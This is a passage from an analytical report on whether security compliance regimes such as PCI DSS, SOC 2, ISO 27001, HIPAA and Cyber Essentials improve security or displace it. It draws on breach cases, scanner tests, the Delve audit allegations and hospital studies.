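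Security specialists disagreed about whether the standard was to blame. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, said in January 2014 that nothing in PCI DSS would have helped Target detect and block the intrusion, and that typical anti-malware products could not find the malicious software. John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, replied that the standard had plenty of relevant controls and that assessors often failed to check them properly. The FireEye alerts, which the press reported two months later, weaken Litan's argument because they show that Target's tools detected part of the attack. Symantec's antivirus software had also flagged suspicious behaviour on the same server. But Pescatore's complaint about assessors doesn't explain why Target's staff ignored the alerts.

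Neiman Marcus, a luxury department store chain, disclosed a breach at about the same time. In January 2014 it put the number of exposed cards at 1.1 million. Michael Kingston, its chief information officer, told Senator Richard Blumenthal in a letter that the company's security measures had exceeded PCI DSS. If so, Neiman Marcus was breached while doing more than the minimum, and the standard had not acted as a ceiling on its security. However, Kingston was explaining a breach to a senator, so he had reason to describe the company's security generously. A company can also exceed the standard on some controls while falling short on others.

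### Does a breach prove non-compliance?

When a company is breached after passing its audit, the card industry replies that the company was not compliant at the time of the breach. Target said in government filings that investigators would probably find it non-compliant, because they almost always reach that conclusion about breached companies.

The reply explains breaches only if breached companies comply less often than other companies that investigators examined just as closely. Verizon's reports show how often ordinary companies comply, using interim checks that its assessors carry out several months before the annual audit, almost always on organisations that have passed a previous one. The table shows the share of organisations that had every required control in place and the average share of missing controls.

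| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check | Controls missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Compliance was rarer still around the time of the Target breach. In Verizon's 2014 report, 88.9% of organisations failed the interim check, according to Digital Transactions. At that rate, even if compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach, four breached companies chosen at random would all be non-compliant 62% of the time, and ten would all be non-compliant 31% of the time. Investigators who spend weeks on one breached company are also likely to find more faults than a routine check would.

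According to Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010), Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to comply and that only 22% of organisations complied when it first examined them. If the 50% is relative to that 22%, about 11% of breached organisations complied. That would contradict the claim that no breached company was compliant, but it would support the weaker claim that compliant companies suffer fewer breaches. It would not prove that compliance prevents breaches, because companies with capable security staff are probably both more likely to comply and less likely to be breached.

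Investigators would probably also find it hard to clear a breached company of every possible failing. One of the 12 requirements is to "develop and maintain secure systems and software". The detailed rules under it are more specific, but after a theft it is difficult to argue that a company's systems were secure. The card companies also benefit from a finding of non-compliance, because it protects the reputation of their standard and can justify a fine.

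So the industry's reply is probably true of most breached companies, but it would also be true of most others. To explain a breach, investigators would need to name the missing control and show that the intruders exploited its absence, as the Senate staff tried to do for Target.

Verizon's figures are better evidence that companies lapse between audits. Verizon blames organisations that attend to their controls only as the annual assessment approaches. The requirement to test security regularly was the hardest to sustain, and only 47.6% of organisations fully met it at the 2023 check. Some failures may be faults that the previous audit missed, in which case the company had never complied. Most companies were also close to passing, since the average organisation lacked fewer than 5% of the controls.

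The steep fall in 2023 may not reflect a real decline across the industry. The percentages for that year fit a sample of about 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant. Even if those 63 were a random sample, the true share of fully compliant organisations could be from about 8% to 25%. A few years earlier, Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon also suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard took up companies' time in 2023.

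### A test shop with 35 planted faults

Most merchants never have an on-site audit, so the quarterly scan is usually the only outside check on their security. Rahaman and colleagues tested how strict the scan is by building an online shop with 35 security faults. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the other six concerned how the shop stored data. The Council's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 detectable faults before passing.

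Researchers ordered scans of an online shop from six companies, four of them approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning company demanded and ordered another, until the shop passed. All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious faults.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Price | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
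|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same scanning technology, so the experiment amounts to five separate tests. The researchers withheld the companies' names, partly because some forbid customers to publish test results.

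No scanner detected that the shop accepted passwords over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could break into its database by typing commands into the login form. The researchers then tried four general-purpose website scanners, and only one found one of the two login-form faults.

In other cases the scanners found a fault and passed the shop anyway. All six detected that the shop's database was open to connections from the internet, which the Council's rules treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that five of the six broke the scanning rules by overlooking faults they had detected, although the paper's abstract gives the number as six. Scanning companies, like auditors, have a reason to be lenient towards the merchants who pay them. Strict scanners can also raise false alarms. Scanner 2, which left the fewest faults unfixed,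 also required the researchers to fix a fault that didn't exist.

Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real websites that took card payments in May 2019, using 17 checks that would not disrupt them. They found at least one violation on 94% of the sites, and 86% had a violation serious enough that the site should have failed. Popular sites had the problem too, with violations that serious on 82% of the 288 sites drawn from the most visited on the web.

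The 86% depends heavily on one check. On 63% of the sites, pages loaded scripts (small programs that run in the visitor's browser) from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had altered them. The researchers' counts imply that between 43% and 66% of sites would still have failed without this check. The researchers assumed the sites had passed their scans, because banks require it, but did not see the certificates. Some sites may also have developed faults since their last scan. The test shop is stronger evidence of shallow checking, because the researchers knew which faults it had when it passed.

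### Version 4.0.1

Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS has been the only active version since the end of 2024. Most of its changes came with version 4.0, which the Council published in March 2022. Companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet the last of the new requirements, which include listing and authorising the scripts on payment pages. This addresses a problem similar to the one Rahaman and colleagues found most often among faults that should have failed a site. Under several requirements, companies must now also provide evidence that they can quickly detect and correct controls that have stopped working, which addresses lapses between audits.

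Another change makes the standard less likely to stop a company from using better controls. A company may now take a "customised approach", meeting the purpose of a requirement with controls of its own design. Earlier versions allowed substitutes only where a technical or business constraint prevented the company from meeting a requirement as written. About a quarter of the organisations that Verizon assessed in 2023 used at least one such substitute.

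Verizon wrote in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether the new version would help companies keep their controls in place, and expected the results to become more visible by 2025. The compliance figures and website survey above predate the new version, so they cannot show its effect. SAP (2026), a business software company, signed a statement in April 2026 that one of its payment products complied with version 4.0.1. This shows that the new version is in use, but not that it has made companies more secure.

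### Whether any retailer cut back

The evidence on payment cards best supports two of the six claims behind "compliance is not security". The test shop shows that scans can be shallow, and Verizon's interim checks suggest that many companies lapse between audits. PCI DSS also did not require companies to encrypt card data throughout their own networks, which supports a third claim, that the minimum was too low. This gap may also be an example of a standard becoming outdated. Carr described the sniffer at Hannaford as "a whole new paradigm", and the gap was still open more than five years later, when attackers breached Target with malware that read card data in memory.

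The evidence that PCI DSS diverted effort from more useful work is much weaker. CIO reported a belief that retailers had spent billions of dollars meeting the requirements and billions more on assessments. Some of that money might otherwise have paid for people to investigate alerts like the ones Target missed, but it might equally have gone to something other than security. Nobody in these accounts measured what retailers' security teams did before and after the standard took effect.

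None of these sources shows a retailer reducing its security to the level PCI DSS required. Target seems to have exceeded the standard in at least one respect, since its FireEye system appears to have been the newer kind of malware detection that Litan said the standard did not require. The Senate staff cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Target's security staff had warned of weaknesses in its payment system before the breach, but it is unclear whether the company acted on the warning. A memo citing PCI DSS as the reason for not acting would be direct evidence of a ceiling, but none appears in these accounts.

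Carr's complaint about his auditors comes closer to showing a ceiling. He said it was "a major problem" that they had told Heartland it was secure, which implies that the company might have done more if it had failed the audit. Verizon also observes that some organisations still do little more than count the required controls they have in place. Both remarks are consistent with a ceiling, but Carr was defending his company after a record breach, and the organisations Verizon describes may have done even less before PCI DSS applied to them.

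## SOC 2 and ISO 27001: what the audits check and how they fail

Software companies use SOC 2 and ISO 27001 to show business customers that they protect data. Unlike PCI DSS, which sets the same list of controls for every merchant, these standards let a company largely choose its own controls, which an outsider then checks. Two companies can therefore hold the same kind of document while one protects its customers' data far better than the other.

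### How a SOC 2 report is made

A SOC 2 report is an attestation by a certified public accountant (CPA) hired by the company being audited. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the rules. SOC reports date from 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy.

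The company first decides which of these subjects and which of its systems the report will cover. For each subject the AICPA publishes trust services criteria, which are broad aims such as limiting access to the people who need it. The company then writes controls to achieve those aims. One company might promise to close a departing employee's accounts within a day, and another within a week. The company also describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate.

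The accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year, and lists each control with the accountant's test and its result. If the accountant checks the accounts of 25 people who left the company and finds three that stayed open too long, the report records an exception. The opinion can still be favourable if the company met the criteria despite the exceptions. If it did not, the accountant qualifies the opinion or, in the worst cases, gives an adverse one.

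Because the company writes its own controls, it can avoid exceptions by promising less. A company that usually closes accounts within two days but sometimes takes four would have many exceptions in its report if it promised one day, and none if it promised seven. Customers who dislike exceptions therefore give companies a reason to write less demanding controls, although the companies' actual practice need not get worse.

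### How a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is a management-system standard. A company first chooses the scope of its certificate. It lists the risks to information within that scope, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and decides what to do about it. It then compares its chosen controls with a reference list of 93 in the standard's annex. It records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it needs, whether they are in place and why it has left out any of the 93. A company that writes no software, for example, could leave out the control on secure coding.

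A certification body first audits the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates run on a three-year cycle, with shorter surveillance audits typically every year or every six months, according to CertBetter's *What Are the Most Common Reasons ISO Certification Gets Suspended?* Missing one of these audits is the most common cause of suspension its author has seen. The certifier DNV normally withdraws a suspended certificate permanently if the company fails to fix the problem, according to its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*.

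Accreditation bodies check ISO 27001 certifiers. For example, IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, approved the compliance company Thoropass as a certifier from 17 August. SOC 2 relies instead on the accountant's licence and on reviews by other accountants.

### A valid certificate that leaves out the main risk

Suppose a company called Larkmoor sells appointment software to clinics. Every night it copies all the patient records from its booking application to a separate database, which a small team uses to study missed appointments. The team shares one password, and nobody logs who reads the data. Larkmoor defines the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate as "the development and operation of the booking application, including staff laptops".

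| System | In scope? | Chance of a breach in a year | Loss from a breach | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Booking application | Yes | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Staff laptops | Yes | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Analytics database | No | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 |

The certifier finds good controls on the application and the laptops and issues a certificate. The certificate is accurate, but it does not cover the database that accounts for four-fifths of Larkmoor's expected loss. A careful auditor might ask where the nightly copies go. A SOC 2 report could have the same gap, because the company chooses which systems to include there too.

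Thoropass' *Your Vendor’s ISO 27001 Certificate Might Not Mean What You Think* advises buyers to look up a supplier in the global database IAF CertSearch and check that the company, certifier, standard and status match the certificate. It also advises them to check for the 2022 edition of the standard, because certificates under the 2013 edition were not valid after 31 October 2025. Larkmoor's certificate would pass all these checks. To find the gap, a clinic would have to read the certificate's scope and ask where else Larkmoor keeps patient records.

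Compliance software can miss the same kind of gap. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* gives the example of a tool that confirms encryption is on for every database it monitors. Someone still has to check that it monitors all the databases that matter.

### Buyers who ask only whether a report exists

A SOC 2 report shows what the supplier promised, how the accountant tested each promise and what went wrong. But if a buyer's purchasing team only records that a report has arrived, the report works like a pass/fail certificate, and the supplier has no commercial reason to pay for a thorough examination.

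Sellers of compliance software advertise directly to companies that don't have SOC 2 when a prospective customer asks for it. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one seller, Scytale, targeted these companies with billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week. Some sellers promise results within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report themselves, so some refer clients to a network of small firms that can.

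The magazine warns that a cheap report may satisfy a contract despite obvious deficiencies. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which performs these examinations, said that any five reports from some providers are identical except for the client's logo. His firm competes with those providers, but he also sits on the AICPA's working group on SOC 2. Another member, Jeff Cook, pointed out that a report is worthless if the business partner rejects it. That gives suppliers a reason to pay for quality, but only if enough partners read the reports.

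Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, said that mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on fees. Some may respond by testing less and others by leaving the market, as the good doctors do in Leland's model.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certification turns out to be flawed, buyers that relied on it may be liable.

### The Delve affair

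Delve is a start-up that sells software to prepare companies for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025, hundreds of its clients received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent.

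In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of those clients published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an analysis of the files that accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to firms that signed without checking. The 575 leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. One clumsy sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports (99.8%), which does not show that the rest of their text was identical. Companies that use the same software could honestly share a stock sentence.

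The test results are harder to explain. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the client had described its business. All 259 Type 2 reports gave the same reasons why four controls could not be tested: the company had had no security incidents, no significant staff changes and no departing customers during the audit period. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance of all 259 doing so would be only about 7%. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report. Someone had filled a row of the spreadsheet with the letter "g", apparently as a test, and the draft report had "g" in place of the company's details.

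Delve denied the accusations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had told clients in December that the email made "falsified claims" and that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It added that the auditors supply the templates, and that reports naturally overlap when companies adopt the same controls.

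A shared set of controls would explain why many companies made the same promises, but not why tests of those promises all had the same results. Delve's better argument is that the reports were drafts. Delve says customers receive a draft to edit before the auditors test the controls, so any test results in a draft could only have been placeholders. The final reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether the auditors then did the tests and replaced the placeholders.

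Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience in a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active customer a free new audit, and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. He did not admit fraud, and said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen the data for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it does not change who wrote the conclusions in the reports.

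In early April Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The Tech reported that Selin Kocalar, Delve's other founder, described this as "parting ways". *The Delve Scandal* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, quotes an unconfirmed leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive supposedly said he had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve was also accused of misusing another Y Combinator company's software, which it denies, so its removal may not have been about the audits. No court, regulator or accounting board appears to have ruled on the allegations.

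### What accountants and accreditation bodies have done

Accounting firms in the AICPA's review programme must have another accountant examine their work every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA warned these reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its examinations implausibly fast, for example, reviewers should take several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier years (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work breaks professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed work.

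Comparing even five files can reveal copying. If a firm copied half of its reports from one template, five reports chosen at random would include at least two copies 81% of the time. If it copied a fifth of them, the chance would be 26%. The comparison would not catch an accountant who varies the wording and still skips the tests. A firm that signs a thousand reports a year would sign about three thousand between reviews.

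From 1 June, the AICPA planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 work before their reviews began. It was also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating firms a badge, and its working group was preparing guidance for readers of the reports. Buyers can already check an auditor's record. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 peer-review records for Secureframe, a compliance vendor, and identified 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports.

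Accreditation bodies can suspend a certifier or withdraw its accreditation, but recent examples do not look like punishment. ANAB, a US accreditation body, lists six suspensions in 2024 and 2025 and at least five withdrawals between February and July 2026, and it describes all of them as voluntary. Two of the withdrawals were because of an acquisition. A certifier in trouble might give up its accreditation before losing it, so these lists cannot show how strict ANAB is. In an earlier case, the Dubai Accreditation Centre withdrew a certifier's accreditation after it sold a quality-management certificate to reporters posing as directors of a nonexistent firm. Such a decision can affect many other customers, as Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* shows.

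### Fraud, displacement and the case for a first audit

If DeepDelver is right, many of Delve's clients held false attestations, but their security did not necessarily get worse. Scape, one of those clients, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed and worked independently of Delve, and that the doubt was about how well anyone had checked them.

A false report could still lead a company to do less. Managers might believe it and leave gaps open, as Carr suggested had happened at Heartland, or it might replace a better audit. DeepDelver's employer was considering a competitor when Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 paid for testing, that would be $30 an hour. Nobody knows whether the competitor's process would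 have made the company fix real weaknesses, but if so, the cheap offer displaced useful work.

The best defence of these audits is that they make young companies adopt formal controls. Such companies often have few until a customer asks for a report. To earn an honest Type 2 report, a company has to control who can reach its data, keep logs and prepare for incidents, and show that it did so for months. KPMG notes that software may lower the cost enough for smaller businesses to afford this.

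DeepDelver's complaint gives this defence some unintended support. In a process that DeepDelver calls fake, each employee still spent about two hours on tasks that included security training and securing a laptop, and the company ran a vulnerability scan. But Delve approved the company under the US health-privacy law even though a few laptops had no disk encryption. This is one company's recollection, and the company might have done the useful parts without an audit.

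It is hard to measure whether ISO 27001 certification reduces security incidents, even with data on many companies. Suppose 20 of every 100 uncertified companies suffer a breach in a year and half of them notice, so 10 report one. Among certified companies, only 15 in 100 suffer a breach, but 12 notice and report it because they monitor their systems better. The certified companies are safer, yet they report more breaches. Scope also complicates the comparison, because a theft from Larkmoor's analytics database would count against a certificate that never covered that database.

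Comparisons of sales or profits are also hard to interpret. A company often seeks a certificate because a large customer demands one, so its sales may grow afterwards whether or not its security improved. Companies that can afford an audit may also have already been growing faster.

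## Hospitals: data security under required safeguards

American hospitals are one of the few groups in which researchers can test statistically whether required security measures displace voluntary ones. HIMSS, an industry association, surveys most hospitals about the technology they use. Laws also require hospitals to disclose many breaches, and those laws differ by state and took effect on different dates. As with companies that hold ISO 27001 certificates, though, hospitals that monitor their systems better will notice more breaches.

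### Three sets of rules

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 is the main US health-privacy law. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data with technical, physical and administrative safeguards, but does not name particular technologies. Some of its provisions are "required" and others only "addressable". Miller and Tucker (2011) explain in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* that encryption is addressable, so a hospital need not use it routinely if its own risk analysis does not justify it.

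Breach-notification laws began in the states. California's took effect in 2003, and by the end of 2008 all but eight states had one. In 26 states, organisations did not have to notify the people affected if the lost data was encrypted, even if the encryption key was lost too. Another ten states exempted encrypted data only if the key had not been compromised. Since the end of 2009, federal law has required hospitals to report breaches affecting more than 500 patients.

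The federal law that added this requirement, the HITECH Act, also committed $19 billion to promoting electronic medical records. To qualify for payments, hospitals had to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of these records, which included a security condition. In the 2019 version of the programme, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had hospitals rather than outside auditors attest "YES" to conducting or reviewing a security risk analysis, installing security updates and correcting the deficiencies they found.

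### Encryption and missing laptops

Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They identified breaches using a list that volunteers at the Open Security Foundation compiled from news reports and freedom-of-information requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised breach. Hospitals with encryption software were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than similar hospitals without it.

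Hospitals with the most valuable records might be both the likeliest to encrypt and the likeliest to suffer a breach. To separate these effects, Miller and Tucker used the state exemptions, which give a hospital a reason to encrypt that does not depend on how tempting its records are. The table shows the share of hospitals using encryption before and after a state's law took effect. (The rises were calculated before rounding.)

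| State's breach law | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covers hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 38% | 52% | 13 |
| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| Leaves out hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 47% | 54% | 8 |
| Leaves out hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% | 7 |

The exemption was associated with a much larger rise in encryption where the law covered hospitals but made almost no difference where it didn't, as one would expect if the exemption itself was the incentive. Using this variation, Miller and Tucker estimated that adopting encryption raised a hospital's yearly chance of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9).

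Miller and Tucker suggest that employees take less care of a laptop when they believe nobody else can read it, and that managers who feel safe from outsiders watch their own staff less closely. In August 2006, for example, a thief took a laptop with details of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. If this explanation is right, the exemption has the effect that multitask theory predicts, where rewarding one safeguard reduces effort on others. But Miller and Tucker call it speculative, and they had no data on staff training or how hospitals controlled access to records.

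The types of breach that increased offer some support. In comparisons of each hospital with itself over time, encryption was associated with more lost equipment and more insider fraud, but not clearly with more theft. In the model that used the state exemptions, only the rise in fraud was statistically clear, and the dataset contains only about 64 cases of fraud.

More reporting is an unlikely explanation. A hospital in an exemption state did not have to report a lost laptop if its data was encrypted, which should have made encryption look better than it was. Miller and Tucker also dropped 39 cases that had become public through official state databases, and the estimate fell only to 1.2 points. Better detection is harder to rule out, because a hospital has to count its laptops before encrypting them all and may then notice when one disappears.

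The evidence also does not fully rule out selection. Hospitals in the first row of the table started at 38%, well behind the others, and encryption was spreading across the country, so some of their 13-point rise may have been catching up that would have happened without the exemption. A simpler linear version of the model also produced estimates that Miller and Tucker considered implausibly large, which they attributed to the difficulty of modelling rare events with a linear model.

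Even if encryption did make staff careless, patients may have been better off. A hospital that loses three encrypted laptops a year has probably exposed fewer patients than one that loses two unencrypted ones. Miller and Tucker counted breaches but did not measure the harm they caused, and they accept that encryption very probably limits the harm from stolen data. Encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to read the records from selling them. All nine breaches in their data with a reported consumer lawsuit happened at hospitals that had encryption.

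This is the best evidence of displacement among the hospital studies, though it concerns effort shifting between safeguards and does not show leading hospitals cutting their security back to a required level. Miller and Tucker recommend promoting training and access controls alongside encryption instead of treating encryption as sufficient. This is consistent with an earlier paper by Kwon and Johnson, which found that policies to prevent breaches and policies to audit staff had more effect together than either had alone.

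### Security bought under pressure

*Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares security investments that hospitals made before a breach (proactive) with those made after one (reactive). Kwon and Johnson modeled how long each of 2,386 hospitals went without a breach over five years. Proactive investments were associated with lower breach rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. However, outside pressure reduced the benefit of proactive investment, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary security investments are more effective than required ones.

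Even given this result, required security can still make hospitals safer. Suppose a hospital's yearly risk of a breach is 2%. A voluntary investment would cut it to 1%, and one made under pressure would cut it to 1.5%. If the hospital would otherwise have bought nothing, the pressure has made it safer. The pressure does harm only if the hospital was going to invest anyway and ended up with something less suited to its needs.

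Selection could also produce the result. Hospitals that act only under pressure may have weaker security staff, who would get less out of the same software. A hospital that invests reactively has already had a breach, so it was probably at higher risk before it invested. More reporting could matter too, because a state that presses hospitals to improve security may also make them disclose more breaches. Better detection is a less likely explanation for the main finding, since the study would have understated how much proactive investments helped if proactive hospitals noticed more of their breaches.

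In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson concludes that hospitals should stop "chasing the past" and invest in security before something goes wrong. A minimum standard might get some hospitals to do that, even if each dollar they spend achieves less than it would if they invested voluntarily.

### Breaches after a hospital attests

The meaningful-use payment programme allows a more direct test. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested to its first stage with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups.

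| Type of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link found | No link found |

The early rise in accidental breaches may have occurred because preparing for attestation took staff away from everyday security. Hospitals may also have found more of the accidents they were already having, since a risk analysis is supposed to uncover problems. New record systems could also have contributed. The programme paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, and Miller and Tucker found more breaches at hospitals with software that brings a patient's records together. All three explanations fit the later fall in breaches, which suggests that any disruption was temporary.

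The pattern for external breaches looks a little more like a ceiling, since hospitals may have improved enough to qualify and then stopped. Attackers may also have adapted. Either way, the hospitals did not necessarily fall back to where they started.

Comparing changes in matched hospitals controls for stable differences between them, such as size, but not for plans already under way. A hospital that had just hired a good security manager might both attest early and have fewer breaches. The results support the view that the standards raised security more than the view that they displaced better practice. But the results are averages, so security could still have declined at the strongest hospitals.

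Another study by the same researchers found that complying with rules such as HIPAA improved the protection of patient information among the worst hospitals, according to Kroll (2014), a security consultancy whose surveys supplied the data. Organisations that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending. These findings are consistent with a standard that improves security at the weakest hospitals but is not enough to make a hospital good at it.

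### Hospitals that adopt security for show

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) looked for decoupling. They distinguish substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it adopts the practice mainly to look legitimate. Their data covers more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and 938 breaches.

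Because a survey can't show whether a hospital's security is symbolic, Angst and colleagues used a model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the years. It rose steeply in one group and stayed fairly flat after 2006 in the other. They identified the first group as symbolic adopters because its hospitals tended to have traits linked in theory to symbolic adoption. They were more often small, old, for-profit and religious, belonged to smaller hospital chains, and were slower to adopt new technology. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in this group, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

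Angst and colleagues then counted each hospital's security technologies, from a list that included firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. Among symbolic adopters, breach risk rose faster at hospitals with more of these technologies, but substantive adopters showed no clear change in the trend. The researchers concluded that security technology helps only when a hospital integrates it into its work, and that integrating it takes at least a year.

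The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The model grouped the hospitals using their breach records, so the fact that one group went on to have many more breaches is not surprising. The effect of technology on the trend was 0.06 in the symbolic group and 0.02 in the other, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01. If the two estimates are independent, the difference could easily be due to chance.

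They counted every hospital in a chain as breached when the chain suffered a breach, on the grounds that most chains share patient records. This helps explain why they found 515 breached hospitals in a period for which Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study had 234. It also means a few events can dominate the results. The number of breached hospitals jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37. Other things equal, for-profit hospitals had roughly 80 times the odds of being in the symbolic group, but this might reflect late breaches at one or two for-profit chains more than how seriously such hospitals take security.

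Across all hospitals, those with more security technology had more breaches. To test whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy technology, Angst and colleagues varied the timing in their analysis, and the results barely changed. They suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers. A simpler explanation is that hospitals with intrusion-detection software may find more of their breaches. By one estimate they cite, organisations discover only one breach in ten. Hospitals with more valuable data may also buy more protection.

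Even if Angst and colleagues describe the two groups correctly, that would be evidence of decoupling, not of a compliance ceiling.

### The stalled revision of the Security Rule

In January 2025 the US health department proposed replacing much of the Security Rule's flexibility with fixed requirements. Its inspector general had found two months earlier that the department's oversight of HIPAA audits was not improving security, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*. The proposal would abolish the "addressable" category and require encryption, with limited exceptions. Hospitals would also need multi-factor authentication, vulnerability scans every six months, and a penetration test and compliance audit every year. Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* reports the department's estimate that compliance would cost everyone the rule covers a total of $9 billion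 in the first year.

More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked the department in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, citing its cost and deadlines. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* (2026) also quotes a White House strategy from March 2026 that warns against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response". The cost objection is mostly about whether organisations with weaker security can afford to meet the new standard. The White House's objection is closer to the concern about compliance ceilings, because it implies that the checklist would take time away from better security work.

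The 2014 study gives that objection some support, because it suggests that hospitals would benefit less from security they were required to buy. Miller and Tucker's results are less relevant than they might seem, because the state exemptions spared hospitals some of the consequences of losing encrypted data, which a requirement to encrypt would not do by itself. The proposal also addresses some risks that encryption does not. For example, certain organisations would have to be told within 24 hours when an employee's access to patient data changes or ends, which could make insider misuse harder.

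The department has not decided which parts, if any, to adopt. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda moved the revision to its list of "long-term actions" and delayed the projected final decision from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The department completed a separate overhaul of HIPAA's privacy provisions in November 2026, but National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) notes that this left the Security Rule unchanged. The rule last changed in 2013, and a hospital can still choose not to encrypt if its risk analysis supports that decision.

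## Cyber Essentials: evidence that a baseline lifts weak organisations

Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the British government launched in June 2014, gives organisations less choice than the HIPAA Security Rule does. To be certified, organisations of any size must have the same five kinds of control in place. Many of the organisations it is meant for have little security of their own, so the scheme is a good place to look for evidence that a simple minimum can improve security at the weakest organisations.

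### Five controls for common attacks

DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, describes the five controls:

- firewalls that let in only necessary traffic from the internet;
- secure configuration, so that computers run only the services they need;
- user access control, so that people can reach only what their work requires;
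- malware protection;
- security updates, which organisations must install within 14 days of release.

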